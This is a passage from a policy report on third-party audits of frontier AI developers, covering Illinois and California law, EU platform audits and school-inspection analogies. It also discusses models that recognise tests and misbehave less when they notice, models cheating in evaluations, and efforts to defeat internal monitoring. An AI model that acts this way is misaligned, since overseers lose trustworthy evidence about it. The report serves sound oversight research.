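### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer does both. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show that it is competent, and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor.

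Two rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee, or its size, depend on the results. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer presumably counts, but it is less clear whether selling the developer other services does.

Under the Act, a developer can't withhold this year's fee because it dislikes the report, but it can hire a more lenient firm next year. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report in the first year could then cost it the remaining $8 million. There are only a few frontier developers, so the firm may struggle to replace a lost client. English schools can't choose more lenient inspectors, because Ofsted decides which ones to send.

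The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, computer systems, national security or public safety. These rules can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, forbid copying or removing them, and restrict note-taking.

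Some of these limits are reasonable, since a stolen copy of a company's security plans could do a lot of harm. But an auditor who can't keep copies will find it hard to verify a detail later or defend a disputed finding. The Act also refers only to access to "materials" and gives no explicit right to interview staff or test a model, which an auditor might need to do to check whether the documents are accurate.

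### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must set out the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, who took part and any conflicts of interest they had.

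The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and a summary on its website and to send a copy of the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

Before publishing the report, the developer can remove whatever it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It doesn't need outside approval for these redactions, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

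The state receives the redacted report too. If officials ask the developer for access, the Act again provides for a version "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. The Act does exempt any full copy that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests they may still obtain one in some cases, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years afterward.

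An Illinois official may therefore know less than the auditor about the problems the audit was meant to find. If the auditor finds a serious weakness in a company's monitoring, the company can argue that describing the weakness would help attackers. This may well be true, but it better justifies withholding the description from the public than from the regulator.

### What happens to a developer that fails

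The attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to publish a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

These are small sums for the companies involved. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If breaking its framework let such a company release a profitable model a week earlier, the fine alone would be unlikely to deter it. Bad publicity might, as it may have at English schools that failed an inspection, but only if the published report gives enough detail about the problem for outsiders to understand it.

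The Act does not require the developer to act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it rejected them. The next year's auditor would presumably notice a continuing breach, but could be a different firm. Employees may notice sooner, and the Act forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation to the state. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report problems internally.

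### Other laws and proposals

California has started to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the results. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, for instance over conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

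California Assembly staff called these organisations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. That is a broader task than checking whether a company has followed its own framework.

California's SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore gives the wrong impression. Developers do have some incentive to take part, because if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it went through an audit under the new standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

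The second law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

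A California bill would go further by placing outside auditors inside AI companies and letting state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. Auditors based inside a company could follow its work as it happens, whereas a yearly auditor mostly has to reconstruct it from records.

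Another Californian proposal would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving AI companies. It would also limit how much of their computing power these companies could use for AI that improves itself (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Both proposals dated from early December 2026, and neither was law.

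Virginia is still studying the idea. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and that lawmakers may therefore consider a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper instead cites SB 384, which directs state officials to evaluate whether such a system is feasible.

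Members of Congress from both parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that under the draft, large developers would hire auditors licensed and overseen by the federal government. A federal audit law could replace the one in Illinois, because the Illinois Act lets developers comply by following federal rules if those rules include audits and incident reporting at least as strict as its own.

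The European Union has put more emphasis on outside testing of models. Companies that sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

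The tests themselves may be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on what an outsider can find comes from METR's review of whether Anthropic's claims about risk were right. That is a harder question than whether the company followed its procedures. The review was not an audit of legal compliance.

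The review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, the case for low risk will weaken as Anthropic's models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

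The value of a "low risk" finding also depends on the method used. Suppose a method gives a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. If high and low risk seemed equally likely beforehand, a "low risk" result would reduce the estimated chance of high risk only from 50% to about 46%. The result is reassuring only if the method would probably have given a different one had the risk been high.

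A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. An auditor could approve the safeguards around one model and return to find that the company has replaced it with a far more capable one. Schools rarely change that much between inspections, even when the inspections are four years apart.

METR's review shows that an outsider can agree with a company's conclusion for less reassuring reasons than the company's own. We can't tell how often this happens from a review of one company that agreed to give METR access. A developer with more to hide might have refused or offered much less access.

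### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

Some technology companies already face compulsory audits. New York City requires them for some hiring software, and the EU has a much larger programme under its *Digital Services Act* (2022). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the companies meet their legal duties, such as explaining how they recommend content and reducing "systemic" risks to users and society.

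The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller firm that specialises in AI.

Auditors generally found that platforms met most of the duties tested, but several reports recorded breaches. Auditors rate each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Overall opinions are therefore hard to compare, because a platform that missed one requirement can get the same opinion as one that missed 20.

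The European rules resemble those in Illinois in some ways but are stricter in several others:

| | Illinois AI developers | Large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The platform |
| Limits on the auditor's ties to the company | No financial interest in either direction | No related non-audit work for a year before or after the audit, and no more than 10 years in a row as auditor |
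| Who receives the full report | The developer | The platform, the European Commission and a national regulator |
| Response to recommendations | None required | The platform must adopt them or justify not doing so, normally within a month |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide annual revenue |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. European platforms can remove confidential material from the published report, but they must give regulators the complete version.

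The stricter rules still leave the auditor dependent on the platform for business. Before the law passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021) that a small number of very large platforms could gain influence over the firms that audit them. The limit of 10 years in a row does little to reduce that influence in the short term, because an auditor could still lose up to a decade of fees.

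Vague duties also make the audits less informative. The law requires platforms to reduce systemic risks through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but doesn't specify how much a risk has to fall. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published its risk assessment on time. But to judge whether its measures to protect teenagers' mental health were effective, for example, the auditor needs a standard and good data, and may have to get much of that data from the platform. If the auditor also adopts the platform's own benchmarks, a positive conclusion may show only that the platform did what it had set out to do.

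## Which lessons from schools carry over to audits of AI developers?

Five of the six main lessons from school inspection carry over to AI developers, though most need changes. A bad report should have consequences the company cares about. Auditors should read records of ordinary work and make some unannounced checks. Two teams should audit each developer, and the developer should choose neither. The sixth lesson, that researchers should compare inspected organisations with uninspected ones, will rarely work for whole companies because there are so few AI developers.

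SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Consequences a company would notice

Failing English schools improved, often without extra money, while schools in Madhya Pradesh that got harsh ratings but no penalty did not improve. AI developers have far more money and expertise than a struggling school, so they should be better able to fix the problems an auditor finds. But a penalty has to be large compared with what a company gains by breaking the rules, and the fines in Illinois are small.

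The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, they are 0.01% and 0.03%.

The first fine is also roughly what an audit costs, so a developer that skipped its first audit could save about as much in fees as it risked in fines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more.

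Publicity may do more than the fines, but probably less than it does for schools. Parents have a strong reason to leave a failing school because their own children suffer there. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, so those customers may keep using a good product whatever the audit found. Large buyers could apply more pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence.

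An insurer that would have to pay for the harm also has reason to read the report closely, and it can charge a careless developer more. This works only if the policy covers harm from AI. Insurers have asked regulators to settle whether they may exclude such harm, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly. Even when a policy covers it, insurers normally cap what they pay, so premiums will reflect moderate accidents better than catastrophes.

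Delaying a company's next model is the consequence most likely to change its behaviour. If a new model would add 5% to a company's annual revenue of $10 billion, a one-month delay would cost about $42 million, 14 times the largest fine in Illinois. Unlike a small fine, a delay also stops the company profiting from the breach.

Delaying a release is a strong penalty, so a wrong verdict does more harm and the company has more reason to deceive the auditor. A delay also helps competitors the law doesn't cover. A reasonable rule would delay a release only for a serious, specific breach, and only until the company fixes it or a second audit team finds that the first was wrong.

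### When the model can recognise the test

Northgate's teachers rehearsed for inspectors and sent troublesome pupils away for the week. An AI company can do similar things. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might examine a well-controlled public product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. A company might also test a model with strict filters and later relax them, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

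The model itself may also behave differently during a test, a problem with no close equivalent in schools. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 researchers gave leading models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were tests. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

In safety tests during 2025 and 2026, some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and some misbehaved less when they noticed. How often this happened varied a lot between models and tests. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks can understate how often models recognise tests.

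Running more tests of the same kind would not correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it break the rule in only about 0.2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

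The researchers in Madhya Pradesh got round a similar problem by checking old homework books. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the record of ordinary operation: what its models did in real sessions, which warnings its monitoring system raised, and how staff responded. The auditor should wait until the work is finished before choosing which days and teams to examine, so that neither the company nor the model can know in advance which sessions will be checked.

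The sample has to be large if the misbehaviour is rare. An auditor needs to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of misbehaviour that happens once in 1,000 sessions. If it happens once in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 sessions and will have to use software to find the suspicious ones. Someone should then check a sample of the sessions that the software did not flag.

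Records can be incomplete, or the company may have altered them. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's account of its work with the computing power it used, a method they call compute accounting. If the logs account for only 70% of the computing that a company's AI agents used, the auditor should ask about the rest. They admit this is technically hard. A simpler safeguard is to make companies keep their logs for at least the interval between audits, because auditors can't sample deleted logs.

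Auditors also can't learn from ordinary records what a model could do in situations that have not yet come up. If nobody has asked it to help design a pathogen, the logs will not show whether it can. Auditors still need tests for dangerous abilities, and the company should not see those tests beforehand. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

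### More releases than audits

AI models change much faster than schools do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A company that kept to that pace would release three or four models between yearly audits. If an audit came at a random point in the release cycle, the newest model it covered would be replaced after 55 days on average.

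More frequent full audits would be wasteful, because much of what an auditor checks changes slowly. Gomez and colleagues rate how fast assurance decays for different parts of a company, and Brundage and colleagues suggest how often to check them. Together, their proposals look roughly like this:

| What the auditor checks | How fast a finding goes out of date | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Once or twice a year |
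| Systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring | Moderately | Once or twice a year, and after a serious incident |
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Quickly | At each major release |
| Settings and behaviour in live use | Within days or weeks | Continuously, with automated checks |

Illinois already has a requirement that could become a trigger for extra reviews. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer writes that report, and no outsider has to check it until the next yearly audit. A short outside review when the report is published would be more useful than the same review six months later, when millions of people might already be using the model.

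If major changes trigger a new review, developers could avoid one by calling a major change minor. Brundage and colleagues note that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should require a new review. The auditor, not the developer, should therefore decide in doubtful cases.

Unannounced checks are worth adding where a company could quickly fix or hide a problem, such as a monitoring system that it can switch back on in an afternoon. They are less useful for checking whether a company recorded its safety decisions, because it can't honestly recreate a year of missing records. If auditors check logs from 12 randomly chosen days a year, they have about a 64% chance of catching a 30-day lapse. They can do much of this sampling remotely, so it is cheaper than sending inspectors to a school.

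Regular reviews are still needed because a developer that has had no incidents and released nothing new would otherwise get little attention, much like the Dutch schools that passed the yearly screening.

### Two teams at each developer

Ofsted's two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools, but nobody tested whether they would have agreed on failing grades. There is more reason to doubt that AI auditors would agree with each other. Ofsted inspectors share a published set of standards and similar training, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and Brundage and colleagues say that no detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier developers is generally accepted.

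This problem is easier to tackle with AI developers because there are so few of them. Ofsted would need thousands of extra visits to send a second team to every school it inspects in a year. Sending a second team to six AI developers would take six extra audits, which would cost $6 million at $1 million each. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money.

Each team should interview staff separately and send its verdict to someone outside the company before the teams confer. The published report should then explain where and why they disagreed. If one team thinks a monitoring system is adequate and the other thinks staff ignore its warnings, readers learn more from reading both views than from a compromise.

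Duplicating only part of the work would be cheaper. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing facts, for instance by attacking a company's safeguards, and analysing existing evidence. Buck thinks these need different skills and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them. One team could do most of the testing, for example, while two others separately judged what the results meant. This could also show the company which disagreements were about facts and which were about how much risk to accept.

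Two teams that use the same flawed test may agree and both be wrong. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes having outsiders apply a different method to see whether the safety conclusion holds up. Repeating an audit with the same method tests reliability, while using a different method is better at revealing a poor one. Auditors should do both, because when teams with different methods disagree, the cause could be either the methods or the people.

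Six pairs of audits would be too few to measure consistency well. Two teams that agree on only 60% of developers in the long run would still agree on all six about 5% of the time. The main benefit of pairing audits is that each company's report gets a second look before anyone acts on it.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Illinois lets each AI developer choose and pay its auditor, whereas an English school has no say in who inspects it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the complaint is reasonable.

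Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still worry about next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor may fear losing access to the company. In financial auditing, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were six developers would get an average of about 17% of its fees from each. Firms with other clients could stay below these levels, but they may hope to sell consulting to AI companies.

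Personal ties are just as hard to manage in such a small field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating a well-paid job at a company while writing a report on it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. If experts are too scarce to exclude the company's recent employees altogether, they would let those employees do only narrow technical tasks.

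It would be safer if developers did not choose their own auditors. A public body could charge every large developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors it picks from an approved list, perhaps by lottery. An auditor would then not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to handle both accreditation and funding.

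The company would still control the auditor's access unless the law guaranteed it. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise companies could get better audit results by hiding their problems. Buck points out that this approach can make ratings less credible. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, once marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then trusted the ratings less. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by reporting a company's refusal to share evidence separately from any weaknesses the auditor found.

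### Too few companies to compare

Researchers could measure the effect of school inspections because there are thousands of schools and outsiders mark the tests, but neither condition holds for frontier AI developers.

For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

difference = 2.8 × √(2 / number in each group) SD

A study with 1,000 schools in each group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations (SD), where the SD measures how much the organisations vary. With three audited AI companies and three unaudited ones, the difference would have to be about 2.3 SD, which would make the average audited company safer than about 99% of unaudited ones.

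Suppose unaudited developers break their own safety rules 20 times a year on average, with an SD of 6. Audits would have to prevent about 14 of those 20 breaches for this comparison to reliably detect the improvement. Preventing five would make audits well worth having, but the study would probably miss the effect. The formula also assumes that researchers already know how much companies vary. If they have to estimate this from the same six companies, the difference must be even larger, about 3 SD.

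There may be no unaudited group to compare against. The six companies in the White House accord all promised to hire auditors by the same date, and the Illinois requirement starts for all large developers on the same day. England had the same problem when it changed its inspection notice period for every school at once. Staggering the first audits in random order would help a little, but six companies would still be a very small sample.

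Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of whether audits work. Suppose the industry has a 2% chance of causing one each year, and audits cut that to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% without audits and 90% with them, so we could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the audits had worked.

Researchers can do better by studying things each company has many of, such as projects, agent sessions and safety warnings. If a developer had 200 internal projects, auditors could examine a random 100 first and compare how well both halves followed the safety rules six months later. They could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the halves, if the projects were largely independent and staff did not pass on lessons from the audited projects to the others.

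Auditors could also plant harmless examples of forbidden behaviour and count how many the company's monitoring catches. The company must not know which cases are planted. To detect a rise in the share caught from 50% to 60%, auditors would need nearly 400 planted cases before the audit and as many after it.

Such studies can show whether audits improve routine safety work, but not whether an audit would make a company's leaders hold back a profitable but dangerous model, because that decision comes up only a few times a year and each case is different.

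Auditors also need to choose some projects at random. If they audit only projects where something has just gone wrong, regression to the mean will make their audits look effective, as it did with inspections of weak schools.

### Three proposals for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues would give each audit a level that tells readers how much to rely on it:

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
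|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample and hidden training runs |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception |
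| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the third was at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment. An Illinois auditor who could only read documents would not meet the second level, which includes interviews and direct tests of models.

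Such levels would also have made Ofsted's totals more informative, since they counted short visits and full inspections alike.

The school evidence suggests introducing simple versions of unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams much earlier than Brundage and colleagues propose. They reserve both for the fourth level, where the aim is to defeat a company that is actively cheating. But an auditor doesn't need special hardware to pick random days from a company's logs or to ask a second team for its own verdict. Waiting for the fourth level would leave the first audits open to the kind of preparation that fooled school inspectors.

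They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. This would help expose poor auditors, but it would not show whether audited companies become safer, much as Ofsted's activity figures did not show whether schools improved.

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up an internal audit team that checks the company's risk controls and reports directly to the board. They say the team could consist of employees, outside specialists or both, but favour a mixture led by a senior internal auditor, which lets outsiders contribute without seeing every secret. Such a team could watch decisions as they happen and review a release within days, which would solve much of the timing problem.

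An internal audit team would do less about independence, because the auditors' salaries, shares and careers would still depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to provide credible assurance on its own. Research on schools still gives some reason to value it, since head teachers reported that inspection worked partly by improving schools' own evaluations. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample of the internal team's work and rely on the rest only if the sample proved reliable. No frontier developer has tested this arrangement in a way that would show whether it reduces risk.

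The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what the audit covers. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

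Several well-paid, independent teams could agree every year that a company had followed a framework that ignored its biggest risk. Rules about timing, duplicate teams and independence would not prevent this. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid it by having auditors examine the whole company and consider harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A broader audit gives auditors more to disagree about, as England found with inspections of teaching quality, so auditors should report their findings on legal duties separately from their wider judgements.

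### Burden and false comfort

Critics of these audits can fairly say that they are certain to burden developers, while their benefits are uncertain. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state AI laws, and a developer could have to answer similar questions for several auditors. Each audit also takes up the time of the staff who know most about safety. Exam results dipped in some English schools in the year of an inspection, perhaps because the inspection took up staff time there too.

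Fees alone are a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but 5% from one that earns $20 million. Desai warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller firms. Illinois avoids this by exempting them, though a small company can also train a dangerous model. A short review of that one model would be better than a full audit of the company.

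The time audits take is a more serious problem. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to cause the most friction, because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. States could reduce the burden by accepting one another's audits where the requirements match. Auditors could also reuse evidence that another team had already checked, except in the parts of the audit they were repeating to test consistency.

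False comfort is the stronger objection, because it could make an audit worse than having no audit. Suppose a state agency catches half of all serious problems through its own checks. An audit catches 30% of all serious problems, but its clean reports lead the agency to relax, so the agency catches only a quarter of the rest. Together they catch 30% + (70% × 25%), or 47.5%, slightly less than the 50% the agency caught alone.

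This could easily happen if readers misunderstand an audit's scope. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that examines a few controls and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Some Dutch schools similarly mistook the absence of warning signs for proof that they were good. Wider access for auditors will not prevent this mistake by itself, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates.

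An audit report should begin with what the auditors could not examine and which kinds of deception they could have missed. It should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level when the company makes a material change, such as replacing the model or loosening its safeguards. The company could then no longer advertise a clean report on an earlier model as evidence about a new one.

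## How should public AI safety bodies be held to account?

Public AI safety bodies should publish how often their own findings turn out to be wrong, and let an independent auditor read the work they keep secret. The US has recently moved in the opposite direction. Officials told its testing center in June 2026 to pause public reports on AI models, and the government later refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found about its framework for reviewing new models. In a better precedent from New York, a state auditor rechecked a city agency's reviews of AI hiring tools and found at least 17 potential problems where the agency had found one.

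### What the bodies can demand

The British and American bodies test models with developers' consent. The other three can demand at least some information by law.

| Body | What it gets from developers | What it publishes | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models, by agreement | Research and reports on trends | Parliament, National Audit Office |
| US testing center (CAISSI) | Access to models, by agreement | Guidance and assessments of Chinese models | Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office |
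| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models and changes to them | Guidelines and a code of practice | EU courts, European Parliament, Court of Auditors, Ombudsman |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Incident reports, risk summaries and redacted audits | A list of developers, and a yearly report from 2029 | State legislature and auditor |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries | A yearly report from 2027 | State legislature and auditor |

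UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and first published an analysis of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers what AI systems can do in controlled tests and does not assess real-world risks, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute depends on good relations with companies and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, for example. This gives it a reason not to upset them, but it still publishes some work that is awkward for them. In July 2026, for example, it wrote about models cheating in its evaluations and about its own attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring.

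The US center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier ones.

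ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center also has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

CAISI may not be the most important body to hold to account. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An audit of CAISI would therefore have missed the people who made those decisions.

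The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the five. It is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

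In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue developers under the state's AI safety law. But the emergency management agency, which collects developers' reports, can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Developers pay the agency's costs under the law, and the agency calculates each developer's share.

The agency must report to the governor of Illinois and the General Assembly by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. Legislators asked for anonymised totals of the safety incidents that officials have reviewed, any suggested changes to the law and whatever else the agency considers relevant. The agency doesn't have to say how many audit reports it read, what it did about the breaches in them or what it missed, so legislators could learn a lot about developers' failures without learning anything about the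 agency's own.

California's emergency office has a similar job under a 2025 law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and relies on government to verify their claims.

### The framework the White House won't publish

The White House says that on 1 August 2026 it finished its framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later the White House went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it.

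Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. In September, Axios reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, and that companies were essentially relying on their memory of what officials had shown them.

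Review is voluntary, but a company can't easily decide whether to volunteer if it hasn't read the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms outside the briefings may not take part for this reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement it had struck with the group that month.

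The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October, which reached the press in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records and withheld every page:

- The framework itself takes up seven pages.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages long, is the record the government cites on its legal authority.
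- The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The second point is plausible, since a list of everyone with early access to a powerful model would help a spy decide whom to hack. It is harder to see why the definition of a covered model must stay secret when officials have already shown it to the companies it covers. Yet the letter said that no part of any record could be separated out and released. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

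The center's own test results have also become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had ordered the pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let the center publish where possible, because open results help other researchers. In August, other members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

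ABC News exaggerates in reporting that the center has stopped publishing its research. The center has issued draft guidance and, with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, the assessments that NIST has listed since the June order cover only Chinese models, so Americans cannot read their government's findings about the newest models from American companies.

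### An auditor checks New York's enforcer

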